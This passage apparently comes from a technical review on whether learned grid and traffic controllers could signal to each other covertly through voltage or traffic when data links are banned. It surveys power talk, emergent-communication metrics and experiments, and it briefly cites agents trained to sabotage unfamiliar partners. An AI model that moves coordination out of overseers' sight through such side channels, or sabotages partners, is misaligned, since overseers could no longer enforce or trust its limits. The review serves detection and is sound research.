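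B can't correct this by checking its own current. Its droop rule fixes the current at 400 − *v* amps, so the current adds no information beyond the voltage reading. A is in a better position because it has a record of its own setting and can calculate what the bus voltage should have been.

Measurement noise is a smaller problem. *Secure and Resilient Low-Rate Connectivity for Smart Energy Applications through Power Talk* (Stefanović, Angjelichinoski and colleagues, 2017) puts its typical standard deviation at 0.01–0.1% of the rated voltage per sample, or 0.04–0.4 V on a 400 V bus. Averaging 100 independent samples reduces this tenfold, to well below the 0.50 V signal, but doesn't remove a load change that lasts throughout the symbol.

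A single converter also has less influence in a larger grid. When ten of the same converters feed a 10 Ω load, each supplies as much current as before. Raising one reference by 1 V now moves the bus voltage by only 0.10 V, but a 10% drop in load resistance still moves it by 0.44 V. Independent load changes partly cancel in a larger grid, so the typical percentage change in load may be smaller, but the actions of the nine other converters also interfere with the signal.

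Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and Popovski (2016), in *Power Talk for Multibus DC MicroGrids*, show that signal strength also depends on the line resistances, the loads and the virtual resistances of all the converters. Engineers can adjust the virtual resistances to strengthen the signal, within limits on how much each converter's power may vary.

### Codes that cope with load changes

In the original power talk study, Angjelichinoski and colleagues test Manchester coding as a remedy for load changes. The sender transmits a 1 as a high voltage followed by a low voltage, and a 0 as the reverse. If a load change pushes both halves of a bit to the same side of the threshold, both converters detect the error, and the sender can return to its normal settings to establish a new threshold. Each bit takes twice as long, but one load change no longer corrupts a long run of bits.

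Converters that transmit at the same time can be hard to tell apart. In *Multiuser Communication through Power Talk in DC MicroGrids* (2015), Angjelichinoski and colleagues simulate converters that use 399 V for a 0 and 401 V for a 1. If three converters transmit at once, each can tell how many of the other two sent a 1, but not which ones. The converters must either take turns or use a code that separates their signals.

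The converters must learn which readings correspond to which bits under the current load. In the study's basic procedure, six converters that take turns need 12 time slots for this calibration, while six that transmit simultaneously need 72. They must recalibrate after the load changes. Simultaneous transmission can still deliver more data when the load is stable.

In a related method, described in a 2017 study by Angjelichinoski, Scaglione and colleagues, each converter sets its virtual resistance according to its available generation capacity. Another converter that works out this setting from the bus voltage learns the capacity, which matters directly for control. One voltage reading can't separate the effects of capacity, demand and line resistance, so the converters step through a prearranged sequence of settings. Each converter also encodes its own measurements in these steps, and the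 others combine them with their own readings to estimate all three quantities. This requires considerably more coordination than detecting a rise in voltage.

### Why the restoring loop interferes

Droop control leaves the bus voltage off its rated value, which in the worked example means 4 V too low. A slower controller, called the restoring loop or secondary control, adjusts the references to bring the voltage back. Danzi, Angjelichinoski and colleagues (2016) state in *Anti-Jamming Strategy for Distributed Microgrid Control based on Power Talk Communication* that all voltage-regulating converters should disable this loop during power talk.

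The loop cancels a voltage signal as it would any error. Suppose the loop has raised both references to 404 V, which holds the bus at 400 V with the original 50 Ω load. If A adds 1 V to its reference, the bus first rises to about 400.5 V. If the loop then subtracts 0.5 V from both references, the bus returns to 400 V and the signal disappears from B's voltage reading.

After this correction, a trace of the signal may remain in how A and B divide the current. A supplies 4.5 amperes and B supplies 3.5, compared with 4 each before. B could detect the change in its own current, though it might mistake this for a change in load. However, the restoring loop that Danzi and colleagues describe also corrects the division of current, which would remove this trace too.

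A brief signal can get through before the loop responds. A longer signal is easier to distinguish from noise but gives the loop more time to cancel it. This limits the faint, slow signals that Chen and Gündüz's formula would allow, at least if a controller sends them as a steady shift in voltage.

Many control loops that restore voltage need to exchange data, so a messaging ban might stop them and make voltage signals last longer, but others might keep running. For example, *Decentralized Bus Voltage Restoration for DC Microgrids* (2024) simulates a decentralized restoring method for three converters on a 400 V bus, alongside a conventional centralized one.

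### Tests and data rates

A DC bus typically takes 1 to 10 milliseconds to settle, so Stefanović and colleagues estimate that power talk can send 100 to 1,000 symbols per second. They consider this fast enough for planning tasks that repeat every 5 to 30 minutes, but too slow for the data that restoring loops exchange.

One of their case studies uses power talk to decide which of six generating units on a 48 V bus should run. Each unit transmits its available capacity, so that the cheapest can supply as much of the load as possible. Very short messages are too imprecise, while longer ones disturb the power supply for longer. The best length is four bits per unit, which keeps the total cost less than 1% higher than with a perfect, free data link. At 5 milliseconds per bit, all six messages take 0.12 seconds.

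Danzi and colleagues simulate nine converters on a 48 V bus that use Wi-Fi for their restoring loop until a radio jammer cuts off some of them. The converters then pause the loop and use power talk, which travels over the bus and is unaffected by the jammer, to report which neighbors they can still reach by Wi-Fi. This takes 0.18 seconds. Two converters that have lost contact stop regulating the voltage, two others take over, and the group restores both the voltage and the equal division of current.

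These power talk results come from models and simulations, but engineers have tested related methods on hardware. *Novel communication method between power converters for DC micro-grid applications* reports reliable transmission at 2,000 bits per second between converters on a common DC bus. Other designs send data through the small, rapid voltage ripple that a converter's switching produces. In *Digital Twin Enabled Talkative Power Conversion*, Hoeher, Leng and colleagues (2026) combine simulations with laboratory tests of this approach. They note that the ripple must be small enough for good power quality but large enough for the receiver to detect each bit.

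*Power Line Communication vs. Talkative Power Conversion* (Hoeher, Leng and colleagues, 2025) lists reported data rates for the wider family of methods, from a few hundred bits per second to about 1 million. Engineers have so far tested these methods only on low-voltage grids. The methods work best over short distances and have no common standard. The highest rates are a poor guide to how fast learned controllers could signal by setting a reference voltage or power level, because such controllers don't control individual switching pulses.

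The hardware tests show that converters can exchange data over an ordinary power bus, and the simulations suggest that droop settings alone can carry it, but engineers supplied the symbols, the timing, the calibration procedure and the pause in the restoring loop. None of these studies tests whether controllers would discover such a scheme if they were rewarded only for good voltage control.

Acting slowly would make that discovery harder. Angjelichinoski, Stefanović and Popovski put the average time between load changes at several seconds to minutes, long enough to send hundreds of symbols by power talk. A learned controller that acts once a minute might face a different load at every step. To recognize another controller's influence, it would have to predict the load well enough or combine evidence from many steps while the restoring loop counteracted that influence.

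## How to tell signaling from ordinary feedback

Power talk works because engineers chose the code. To find out whether training has produced a similar code, an experimenter needs a test that ordinary feedback control would fail. Good performance without messages isn't enough, because controllers can achieve it without signaling. For example, two traffic lights can learn a fixed 30-second offset in the simulator, so that cars leaving the first arrive on green at the second. Neither light then needs any information about the other. Similarly, two inverters can keep a whole line within voltage limits by each correcting its own voltage. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* that agents can sometimes earn as much reward through a learned convention as through communication.

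### What a green light reveals

Suppose intersection A has a detector that the next intersection, B, cannot read. Demand at the detector is heavy or light, each with probability ½. A holds a long green with probability 0.9 when demand is heavy and 0.2 when it is light. An observer who knows these probabilities and sees a long green can raise the probability of heavy demand from 50% to 82%. A short green lowers it to 11%. On average, A's choice reveals

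I = H(0.55) − ½H(0.9) − ½H(0.2) ≈ 0.99 − 0.23 − 0.36 = 0.40 bits

H(*p*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event with probability *p*, and 0.55 is the overall chance of a long green.

Lowe and colleagues call this kind of dependence positive signaling, meaning that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it observes or does. The same calculation works for actions. Positive signaling is almost automatic in a road network because any sensible controller gives more green time to a longer queue. A could therefore reveal the same 0.40 bits even if B ran on a timer.

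Positive signaling can arise by accident even when agents can send messages. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on one-round games with new random payoffs each time. The agents could exchange symbols before acting, and their symbols came to predict their own next actions. In games with two actions per player, speaker consistency, a measure of this link, reached 0.202. The researchers then trained agents with every symbol replaced by a random one before the other agent received it, so that no message could have any effect. Speaker consistency was 0.198, indistinguishable from the first result.

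Messages and actions were linked because the same network layers fed both, so features that separated actions also separated messages. With separate networks for actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028. With the shared layers, anyone who logged only the messages and actions would have found an apparent code, even though the agents were not communicating.

### Whether the neighbor responds

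Positive listening means that an agent behaves differently because of a signal it receives. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (2021) calls this "a relatively weak demand" even for messages. The demand is weaker still for traffic lights, because B normally responds to arriving cars anyway.

A correlation between A's action and B's next action doesn't establish listening, since rain or rush hour could drive both. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measure causal influence instead. They change one agent's action, hold the rest of the situation fixed, and compare the other agent's action probabilities with their average over the alternatives. For A and B, the influence of A's action *a* is

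c = D[ p(b | a, s) ‖ Σ p(b | a′, s) p(a′ | s) ]

Here *b* is B's action, *s* is B's situation, and the sum runs over the actions *a*′ that A could have taken. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. If B extends its green with probability 0.6 after a long green at A and 0.2 after a short one, the influence averages 0.12 bits.

The situation *s* has to include the memory in B's network, or earlier events could explain the link. At intersections, A's action reaches B only through B's later detector readings, so holding those readings fixed would remove the effect. Instead, the experimenter has to rerun the simulator from the same moment with the same random arrivals, change only A's green, and compare what B does half a minute later. Influence that occurs in short bursts can also be hard to see in an average. When Jaques and colleagues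 gave their agents a message channel, an agent's influence rose above its own mean in fewer than 10% of time steps.

This test rules out a common cause, but it doesn't rule out ordinary feedback. B would show influence even if it followed a fixed rule that adds a second of green for every waiting car.

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate the part of an action's effect on the outcome that runs through other agents' responses. In their main example, an AI system suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. A different suggestion might look better only because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. Their method compares three versions of events. For the two intersections, these could be:

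1. A holds a long green, B responds, and the total delay is 440 vehicle-minutes.
2. A holds a short green, B responds to that, and the delay is 500.
3. A holds the long green, but B does what it would have done after the short one, and the delay is 480.

In this invented case, changing A's green adds 60 vehicle-minutes in total, and the change in B's response adds 40 by itself. Estimating such effects from recorded data requires an assumption about how chance enters the process. A simulator that can repeat its random draws can run all three versions directly.

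A large effect through B means that training could have rewarded A for prompting B's response. It doesn't show that training did, because A might hold the long green only to clear its own queue and benefit from B's response as a side effect.

### Masking the trace and replacing the partner

Another approach is to hide or scramble B's view of A and measure how much performance drops. Lowe and colleagues warn against doing this after training. Neural networks are sensitive to inputs unlike those they trained on, so setting a message to zero can make a policy fail even if the messages never carried useful information. Substituting realistic readings from another simulation run should reduce this problem.

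Realistic substitutes don't solve another problem with physical traces. B's detector reading reflects both what A did and how many cars B has to serve. Scrambling it removes B's information about its own queue, so performance would drop even if B had never inferred anything about A.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes a policy that first estimates named quantities, such as a teammate's orientation, and then acts on those estimates. When Grupen overwrote the estimates during games, the loss in performance distinguished policies that coordinated from policies that acted independently. A traffic controller built this way could estimate its own queue and A's phase separately, so an experimenter could corrupt only the estimate of A's phase. A drop in performance would then be good evidence of state reading, but not of signaling by A.

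The partner replacement test swaps B for a separately trained controller and measures the loss in performance. A loss indicates learned coupling, and it can be large. *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) reports that one group of agents playing Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a perfect score of 25, averaged about 24 points with their training partners and 6 with separately trained ones. But a loss doesn't establish signaling, because any mismatch in learned behavior can cause one. Two traffic lights that had learned different fixed offsets would also clash, although neither responds to the other.

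The test can also exaggerate differences when training rewards agents for doing badly with unfamiliar partners, as some methods for producing varied partners do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) explains that such agents learn to recognize an unfamiliar partner and sabotage the game, even when the two use similar conventions. Ordinary traffic training doesn't include this reward, so mismatched timing is the more likely source of error there.

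### Retraining the sender

Whether A's behavior is implicit signaling depends on why training reinforced it, so the most direct test is to train A again with a B that cannot observe A's effect. If the new A still holds a long green with probability 0.9 or 0.2, all 0.40 bits came from serving its own queue. If the new probabilities are instead 0.8 and 0.3, A's choice reveals 0.19 bits. The other 0.21 bits depended on B's ability to react, and only they are evidence of signaling.

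Replaying green times recorded from the original B would be a better substitute for B than a timer. A timer would change the traffic between the intersections, which could alter the best way for A to serve its own queue. The recorded times keep the usual mix of long and short greens but no longer depend on A. However, badly timed greens at B can still make cars back up to A. The results also vary with the random start of training, so the experimenter needs many retrained copies of A to know whether 0.21 bits is more than chance variation. A signal may also not show up in the choice between long and short greens, for example if A releases a small group of cars slightly early.

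A might also learn to send cars in large groups simply because B gives long queues more green time. Training would then have favored the grouping because of B's response, but B would only be counting cars, so it would be unclear whether the grouping was a signal. A second version of the experiment could let B respond to the cars in front of it but prevent it from inferring why A released them.

The closest existing method is off-belief learning, which Hu, Lerer and colleagues developed for the card game Hanabi (*Off-Belief Learning*, 2021). Players see everyone's cards except their own, and can use a limited number of hints to reveal a color or number in a partner's hand. A hint that a card is green conveys the same fact whoever gives it, and Hu and colleagues call such facts grounded information. Two players might also have a convention of naming a card's color only when the card can be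 played. An agent trained with the basic form of off-belief learning uses the fact but not the convention, because it interprets its partner's past actions as if the partner had picked them at random.

These agents averaged 20.92 points without relying on conventions. They still learn to accept some disadvantage to give useful hints, because they expect their partners to act on the facts. So a comparison between ordinary and off-belief training would measure the contribution of conventions but miss signaling through grounded information. A practical advantage of the method as a baseline is that it converges in principle to the same policy from any random start. However, its formal treatment covers turn-taking games, while neighboring intersections act at the same time.

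Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (*The Convention Gap*, 2026) look for the same kind of extra information without retraining the players. For each card played in Hanabi, they calculate the exact probability that it will fail, given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. They prove that it approaches zero over many games if the deck is fairly shuffled, the player uses only what the game has shown, and the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content.

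The gap was 26.2 percentage points in human pairs and −0.6 points in pairs of rule-based programs. Fukushima and colleagues also tested five levels of off-belief agents, each trained to interpret past actions as if agents one level below had chosen them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level to 21.7 at the fifth, as agents inferred more from their partners' choices.

A positive gap can come from a partner who simply prefers to hint at playable cards, so it doesn't prove a shared convention. The gap can also be zero even when the partner's choices were informative, because a player who plays only cards that are certain to succeed scores exactly zero with any partner. Most of the rule-based programs' plays were of this kind. A road version would need to forecast traffic from detector readings alone as exactly as a player can count cards, and any error in the forecast could look like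 signaling.

### Pursuers slower than their prey

Grupen and colleagues measured implicit signals in a chase on a plane whose opposite edges connect. Three pursuers try to catch one evader, which a fixed formula steers toward the widest gap between them. The pursuers receive 50 points for a capture and lose 0.1 for each step without one. Each pursuer learns separately.

Pursuers slower than the evader almost never catch it by acting randomly, so they have almost nothing to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore used two training curricula. In the first, the pursuers began 20% faster than the evader and slowed in stages to 40% of its speed. In the second, the algorithm also learned, early in training, from data collected while the pursuers followed a simple rule of heading straight for the evader. Pursuers trained without either curriculum, at a constant 70% of the evader's speed, never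 received a positive reward.

The trained pursuers had three baselines:

- "Greedy" pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored one another.
- "Pincer" pursuers followed a hand-written rule that uses teammates' positions to encircle the evader.
- "Partial" pursuers had the same training, but each could observe only itself and the evader.

The greedy pursuers began to fail once they were no faster than the evader. The pincer and partial pursuers succeeded at somewhat lower speeds but failed at 80% of the evader's speed and below. The fully trained pursuers still succeeded at 50%.

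The partial pursuers could not see one another, but they coordinated well enough to beat the greedy pursuers because each learned to approach from its own fixed side. Their failure at lower speeds is the best evidence in the study that the fully trained pursuers used one another's positions. But it doesn't separate state reading from signaling, because the partial condition removed every pursuer's view of its teammates. Isolating signaling would have required keeping one pursuer's view and blinding only its teammates.

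To measure signaling, Grupen and colleagues used "instantaneous coordination", the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's next action. It reached 0.375 bits per step for the fully trained pursuers, compared with at most 0.15 for the baselines. They conclude that their pursuers rely heavily on implicit signals.

The measure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because the score also rose slightly for greedy pursuers at low speeds. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination" and trace it to the evader. Slow greedy pursuers happen to form a triangle, the evader zigzags inside it, and each pursuer turns to follow. Their movements become related because all of them track an evader that reacts to all of them. A shared queue or bus voltage could make two controllers' actions related in the same way.

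The measure can also be too low because it averages over all situations. Lowe and colleagues describe an agent that always uses its partner's message but scores zero, because its best reply to the same message differs from one game to the next.

The 0.375 bits are therefore neither a count of deliberate signals nor an upper limit on them. The pursuers also had little to tell each other, since each already observed all the others' positions and the only private information was what each would do next.

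### Games in which one agent knows more

Jaques and colleagues found a clearer case of signaling in a game called *Cleanup*, in which agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river. One agent learned to move only when it was going after an apple, so its movement was in effect a binary code for whether apples were available. When it moved, a neighbor could infer that there was an apple that the neighbor couldn't see, and the neighbor changed its action.

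This agent had private information, and its neighbor responded to the trace. But training directly rewarded it for causally influencing other agents' actions, as well as for apples. The other agents, trained without the influence reward, kept wandering while they waited for apples, so their movement revealed much less. The evidence for the code comes from analyzing individual high-scoring runs, so it isn't clear how often training produces such a code.

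The agents in *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* received even more help, in the form of a shared mapping between messages and "scouting" actions, such as hints. One version fixes a random mapping at the start, and the agents learn which messages to send and how to use them. Another first trains the agents with an ordinary message channel, then has them send the messages through scouting actions.

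In the first test, *Guessing Numbers*, three agents each have a digit that only the others can see. A hint reveals whether one segment of the digit's seven-segment display is on or off. The choice of hint can carry a second message through the shared mapping. Agents trained with this random mapping finished in 8.63 steps on average, while two baselines without it took about 12.4. Each game has exactly three guesses, so the mapping cut the number of hints from about 9.4 to 5.6.

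In *Revealing Goals*, four agents search a 5 × 5 grid for targets that only their teammates can see. Agents using the random mapping scored 2.17 times as high as the baselines. In four-player Hanabi, the best version averaged 24.91 points, against 23.81 for the best earlier learning method. The Hanabi figures, however, come from the best of several training runs.

The Hanabi version used a scheme from puzzles in which people guess the color of their own hat. The scheme lets one public action give two listeners different information. Suppose there are eight colors, numbered 0 to 7, and the speaker sees a 3 on one listener and a 7 on the other. The speaker adds the numbers to get 10, divides by 8, and announces the remainder, 2. The listener who sees the 7 can then work out that their own number is 3, and the listener who sees the 3 can work out that theirs is 7.

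All the agents in *Guessing Numbers*, including the baselines, eventually found their digits. The baselines took the same kinds of actions in the same game, so they could in principle have developed their own code, but their longer games suggest that ordinary training left much of the available capacity unused. The experiments show that agents can make good use of a code designers provide, but they give little evidence that agents would invent one.

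*Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) extends this line of work to other environments, including the driving simulator MetaDrive. It still assumes that the environment reports each signaling action to every other agent. On a real road, that report would be a data message, so a messaging ban would remove it.

### What roads and grids have in common with these games

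Traffic and grid controllers often share two of the conditions in these experiments. Many train jointly, and some have a common reward, as in the voltage environment of Wang and colleagues. They also have private information from local detectors and meters.

The agents in these settings differ most in what they can observe. In pursuit games, pursuers see their teammates' exact positions, and Hanabi players see which hint a partner chose. Traffic signal controller B detects only cars, and an inverter measures only a voltage that many devices affect.

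The games also penalize signaling only lightly. In *Guessing Numbers*, a hint loses 0.1 points and a correct guess earns 10. The implicit-channel framework relies on scouting actions and does not yet cover environments without them. A green light or a change in reactive power would have to serve as both signal and control. Wittner gives this dual role as one reason implicit communication often performs worse than messages.

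Traffic and grid controllers are probably also under less pressure to coordinate. Slow pursuers get no reward unless they work together, but an intersection's controller can learn to keep queues fairly short even if it treats its neighbor's cars as random arrivals. Training in each of the game experiments also had extra help from a curriculum, a reward for influence or a ready-made code. A designer could add any of these to traffic or grid training, for instance by starting with light traffic and gradually increasing it, but a standard reward for short queues or steady voltage includes none of them.

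## Simulated and fielded traffic-signal controllers

Drivers on a main road sometimes get a "green wave", in which each light turns green as they reach it. Learned controllers that produce green waves appear to be coordinating, so green waves are a natural place to look for signaling. Simulated controllers have learned to produce them, but in the clearest published case the controllers had direct data about one another.

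### A green wave with shared data

In *VissimRL*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) present software that connects reinforcement-learning algorithms to Vissim, a commercial traffic simulator that many transport agencies use. They trained controllers for three intersections in a row, 300 meters apart. All traffic went straight ahead. Average demand stayed constant, at 1,200 vehicles an hour at each end of the main road and 800 on each side-street approach. At each decision, a controller either kept its current phase or switched to the other one. The reward combined waiting time, throughput and speed.

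At 50 km/h, a car takes 21.6 seconds to cover 300 meters, so each light would ideally turn green 21.6 seconds after the one before it. In the part of the simulation that Chang and colleagues analyze, the delay between the first two eastbound lights was 20 seconds. The main road had 23 seconds of green and 17 of red, close to the 3:2 ratio of the traffic, and the green phases lined up in both directions.

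Each controller received the observations of all three intersections, including their current phases and the time since the last change. The second controller could therefore time its green by reading the first controller's phase directly, so the wave doesn't show that the controllers inferred anything from the traffic.

Timers could also have produced this pattern. The green and red add up to a 40-second cycle, so a 20-second delay is half a cycle. Two lights half a cycle apart have the same delay in each direction, so one pattern could serve both eastbound and westbound cars. If the controllers used the software's default of one decision every five seconds, 20 seconds was also the closest they could get to 21.6 seconds.

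In another test, on a simulated network of five intersections in Taoyuan, Taiwan, the learned controllers cut the average delay from 560 seconds per vehicle under fixed timing to 209. Fixed timing can't respond to traffic, so much of the gain could come from each light adapting to its own queues. Neither result supports anything above physical interaction, the lowest step of the scale. VissimRL includes a setting that limits observations to one intersection, but Chang and colleagues used it only for single-intersection control. Training the three controllers with that setting would show whether the wave can form without shared data.

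### A corridor without shared data at run time

Kwesiga, Guin and Hunter (2025), in *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers with that shared view but operated them without it. They simulated seven intersections on North Avenue in Atlanta, using traffic counts from an afternoon peak in April 2023. Each controller observed the number of vehicles in each of its lanes, back to the previous intersection, and how long its current phase had been green. During training only, a second network called the critic used the observations of all seven intersections to estimate each controller's future reward.

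The researchers compared the learned controllers with the timing plan in use on the street, which they ran in an emulator of the same control software. Over ten simulated runs, the learned controllers cut travel time along the corridor by 2% in the direction the plan favors and by 24% in the other. Through traffic on the cross streets also had shorter delays. The learned controllers still outperformed the plan when traffic volumes were 5% higher or 10% lower.

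These controllers were trained jointly and exchanged no messages at run time, so they could in principle have learned to get information about one another from the traffic. However, they had little reason to signal, because each controller's reward counted only delay at its own intersection. Better service downstream helped it only indirectly, for example by keeping a queue from backing up.

The observations also left out most of the information an implicit signal would need. Each controller acted only on the current vehicle counts, so it could not distinguish a tight platoon from scattered cars, or moving cars from standing ones. This means it could not have recognized an early release like the one in the stadium example.

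Kwesiga and colleagues credit the reward and the central training for the gains on both main and cross streets. They didn't train controllers separately for comparison, so the contribution of joint training is unknown. The results show only physical interaction.

### Arriving cars as demand

A simpler explanation for good performance on such a corridor is that each controller treats arriving cars as demand and learns nothing about its neighbor. The detector layout makes this plausible, because the counts cover the whole road back to the previous light and so already include every car that will arrive in the time it takes to drive that road. On a 300-meter road at 50 km/h, that is roughly the next 21 seconds. Because the neighbor's phase would only help to predict later arrivals, and the Atlanta controllers could reconsider a green every second once it had passed its minimum length, they had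 little to gain from inferring that phase.

Evidence about the upstream light would be more valuable to controllers with shorter detectors. If the detectors cover only the last 50 meters, a moving car appears less than four seconds before it reaches the stop line, and the controller then has to guess whether more cars are following.

Rules that involve no learning provide another check on the demand explanation. MaxPressure subtracts the number of cars already on the road ahead from the number waiting to enter it, and gives the green to the movement with the largest difference. If one approach has 10 cars waiting and 8 on the road ahead, and another has 6 waiting and an empty road ahead, the differences are 2 and 6, so the shorter queue gets the green. Neighboring lights that follow this rule avoid sending cars into full roads without any information about each other's upcoming signals. They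 do need a count of cars on the outgoing roads, which a messaging ban would cut off if a neighbor's detectors supply it.

PressLight, a learned controller from 2019, uses this imbalance, or pressure, as a penalty in training. The penalty encourages neighbors to balance their queues without exchanging messages, but gives them a poor incentive to signal. Suppose an intersection has 10 incoming cars and 6 outgoing ones, a difference of 4. If its neighbor clears 4 of the outgoing cars, the difference rises to 8, which lowers the first controller's reward until it sends more cars. The reward in *CoordLight* penalizes the queues on both sides, so the same change would increase the first controller's reward if the cleared cars had been standing in a queue.

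*CoordLight* compares MaxPressure with several learned controllers on simulated networks based on three cities. MPLight uses a pressure reward, while CoLight and CoordLight use data from neighboring intersections. The table gives average travel times in seconds for the busiest traffic dataset in each city.

| Controller | Jinan (12 intersections) | Hangzhou (16) | New York (196) |
|---|---|---|---|
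| Fixed timing | 346 | 359 | 1,660 |
| MaxPressure | 274 | 349 | 1,536 |
| MPLight | 301 | 282 | 1,597 |
| CoLight | 276 | 297 | 1,476 |
| CoordLight | 199 | 251 | 1,039 |

In Jinan and New York, MaxPressure performed about as well as CoLight, even though CoLight is trained and uses data from neighboring intersections. Responding to demand, including demand on the road ahead, can therefore explain much of what looks like coordination. It doesn't explain all of it, since CoLight was clearly better in Hangzhou, and CoordLight's travel times were 27% to 32% shorter than MaxPressure's in all three cities.

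### What CoordLight's controllers receive

CoordLight's controllers use neighbor data in operation as well as in training, so its advantage is not good evidence of state reading. Each controller receives readings from its own intersection and, through local communication, from its neighbors to the north, south, east and west. One part of its network weighs each neighbor's readings, and another keeps a memory of earlier ones. During training only, the critic receives all of this and the neighbors' current actions. A messaging ban would remove four of the five sets of readings that each controller uses to choose a phase.

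The readings are unusually detailed. For each incoming lane, they include the numbers of stopped, entering, leaving and moving vehicles, the distance from the end of the queue to the nearest moving vehicle, and the number of vehicles closely following that vehicle. The last two describe an approaching platoon.

The researchers trained five versions of the design on the busier Hangzhou data to find out which parts matter. A version that used simple vehicle counts had longer queues, lower speeds and longer travel times than the full design. Details about approaching cars therefore help, but a controller can use them to forecast its own queue without inferring anything about the light that released the cars.

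Another version, without the part of the network that weighs neighbors and remembers earlier readings, quickly settled on a much worse policy. Because this change removed both the weighting and the memory, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. Removing the neighbors' actions from the critic made training slower and less stable, although the controllers never receive those actions in operation. This suggests that accounting for the neighbors' effects makes learning easier, which is consistent with the controllers interacting physically.

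None of these tests removes the neighbor data from a trained controller, or removes only that data before training, so they don't show how CoordLight's controllers would perform without messages.

The researchers also tested controllers trained on exact readings by adding random errors to the measured position of the nearest moving vehicle, with a standard deviation of up to 30 meters. Travel time rose by just over 2% at worst. It would probably have risen more if the controllers had relied on a code in the exact position of platoons. The vehicle counts stayed exact, however, so the test doesn't rule out a code based on how many cars arrive together.

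### What messages add

Adding messages between controllers would bring no benefit if they could already learn everything they needed from the cars they observed. *Learning to Communicate with Reinforcement Learning for an Adaptive Traffic Control System* (Vanneste, de Borrekens and colleagues, 2021) made an early comparison of controllers with and without messages, using a simulation of two intersections joined by one road. Both controllers received the same reward, based on waiting times at both intersections, but each observed only its own approaches.

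One pair of controllers learned independently and had no data link. In the other pair, each controller could send five numbers to its partner, and training adjusted these messages based on how well the receiver performed with them. Over five training runs for each pair, the best average reward was −1,986 without messages and −1,555 with them (closer to zero is better). The paper reports an 8% improvement, but these figures imply about 22%.

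The independent pair had some of the conditions for implicit signaling: a shared reward, private information and a road between them. Their lower reward suggests that the traffic didn't carry all the information that messages could, or that the controllers didn't learn to use what it carried. The experiment didn't test for implicit signaling, so they may still have signaled a little. Their networks used current readings, including the speed and position of the first car in each lane, so they had little chance to detect patterns over time.

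Vanneste and colleagues also tested the trained messaging pair with every message replaced by the one an empty intersection would send. In light traffic this made little difference, because the replacement was nearly correct. In heavier traffic the reward fell, and at the highest inflow it was lower than that of the pair trained without messages. The controllers evidently used the messages, but the test gave them false information rather than none, so it doesn't show how well they could have managed by observing only the cars.

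*HALight* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies whether messages between controllers can make up for missing detector readings. The simulations cover networks of 9 and 16 intersections in Hangzhou. At the start of each simulated hour, every incoming lane had a set chance, from 0% to 40%, of losing its readings for the whole hour. HALight's controllers send encoded observations and a learned message of eight numbers to adjacent intersections. Training penalizes the total number of vehicles waiting in the network.

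Of all the controllers in these traffic studies, the ones that come closest to meeting the conditions for implicit signaling are this study's comparison controllers, which exchange no messages. Each has its own neural network with a memory and trains alongside the others with a central critic. The study treats the task as cooperative and adds up the local rewards across the whole traffic network. Because of the missing readings, a neighbor often has information that a controller lacks.

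In the larger network with heavy traffic, when all the detectors worked, the average travel time was 304.8 seconds with the controllers without messages and 304.2 seconds with HALight. When each lane had a 40% chance of losing its detector data, the averages were 317.0 and 314.3 seconds. HALight also updates its controllers one after another during training, so messages may not explain the entire difference.

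With the controllers that had no messages, travel time rose by only about 12 seconds when two-fifths of the lanes had no readings. These controllers might have inferred the missing queues from traffic on other lanes, which could involve state reading. But they could also have learned to give lanes without readings a green at regular intervals. Fixed timing, which uses no detectors, had a travel time of 333.0 seconds, only 16 seconds longer.

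The role of memory is equally unclear. Without memory, HALight typically had longer waiting times, especially in heavy traffic. Memory could help a controller follow its neighbors' behavior over time, but it could also help it track elapsed time. The observations include the current phase but not how long it has lasted, so a controller without memory cannot tell when a lane last had a green light.

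Hu and colleagues then dropped up to half of the messages between trained HALight controllers, in the same network and with the same 40% chance of losing each lane. Travel time changed by less than about 0.6 seconds. HALight was only 2.7 seconds faster than controllers without messages in this setting, so losing half the messages could make little difference. The result therefore doesn't show that the controllers got the missing information from the cars instead. They didn't test a complete cutoff.

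The study also tests a version of PressLight with memory and one neural network shared by all intersections. In the larger road network with heavy traffic, its travel time was 305.6 seconds with full readings and 363.5 seconds with readings missing from 20% of lanes. At 30%, training failed. The pressure reward is probably not the main cause of the poor performance, because another method with a shared neural network but no pressure reward did almost as badly at 20%.

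### Controllers on real streets

All of these learned controllers ran only in simulation. Kwesiga and colleagues wrote in 2025 that reinforcement learning remained largely untested for the complex, coordinated signal plans used on real streets. Their baseline plan is typical of those streets. Detectors can lengthen or shorten individual greens, but the lights share a 120-second cycle. Engineers choose the delays between lights, so the lights need only synchronized clocks to coordinate.

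Adaptive signal systems have operated on streets for decades without reinforcement learning. SCATS, which began in Sydney, selects from signal plans that engineers have prepared. Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University installed at nine intersections in Pittsburgh in 2012, recalculates each intersection's schedule from the cars it detects. Each intersection also sends its neighbors a forecast of the cars it is about to release, so a downstream controller doesn't have to infer this from the first cars of a platoon.

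Around 2020, the company Vivacity Labs and the transport authority for Greater Manchester began trials of reinforcement-learning controllers at live junctions in Salford. According to public accounts, the controllers were trained in simulation, but it is unclear whether those at neighboring junctions were trained together or what data they exchange. There seems to be no public account of a street network whose controllers were clearly trained jointly and then ran without a data link between them.

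Inference could also be more useful with real detectors than in these simulations. Kwesiga and colleagues assume that cameras or connected vehicles can count every car back to the previous intersection, but many intersections rely on sensors in the road near the stop line, which detect a car only shortly before it arrives.

### The missing experiment

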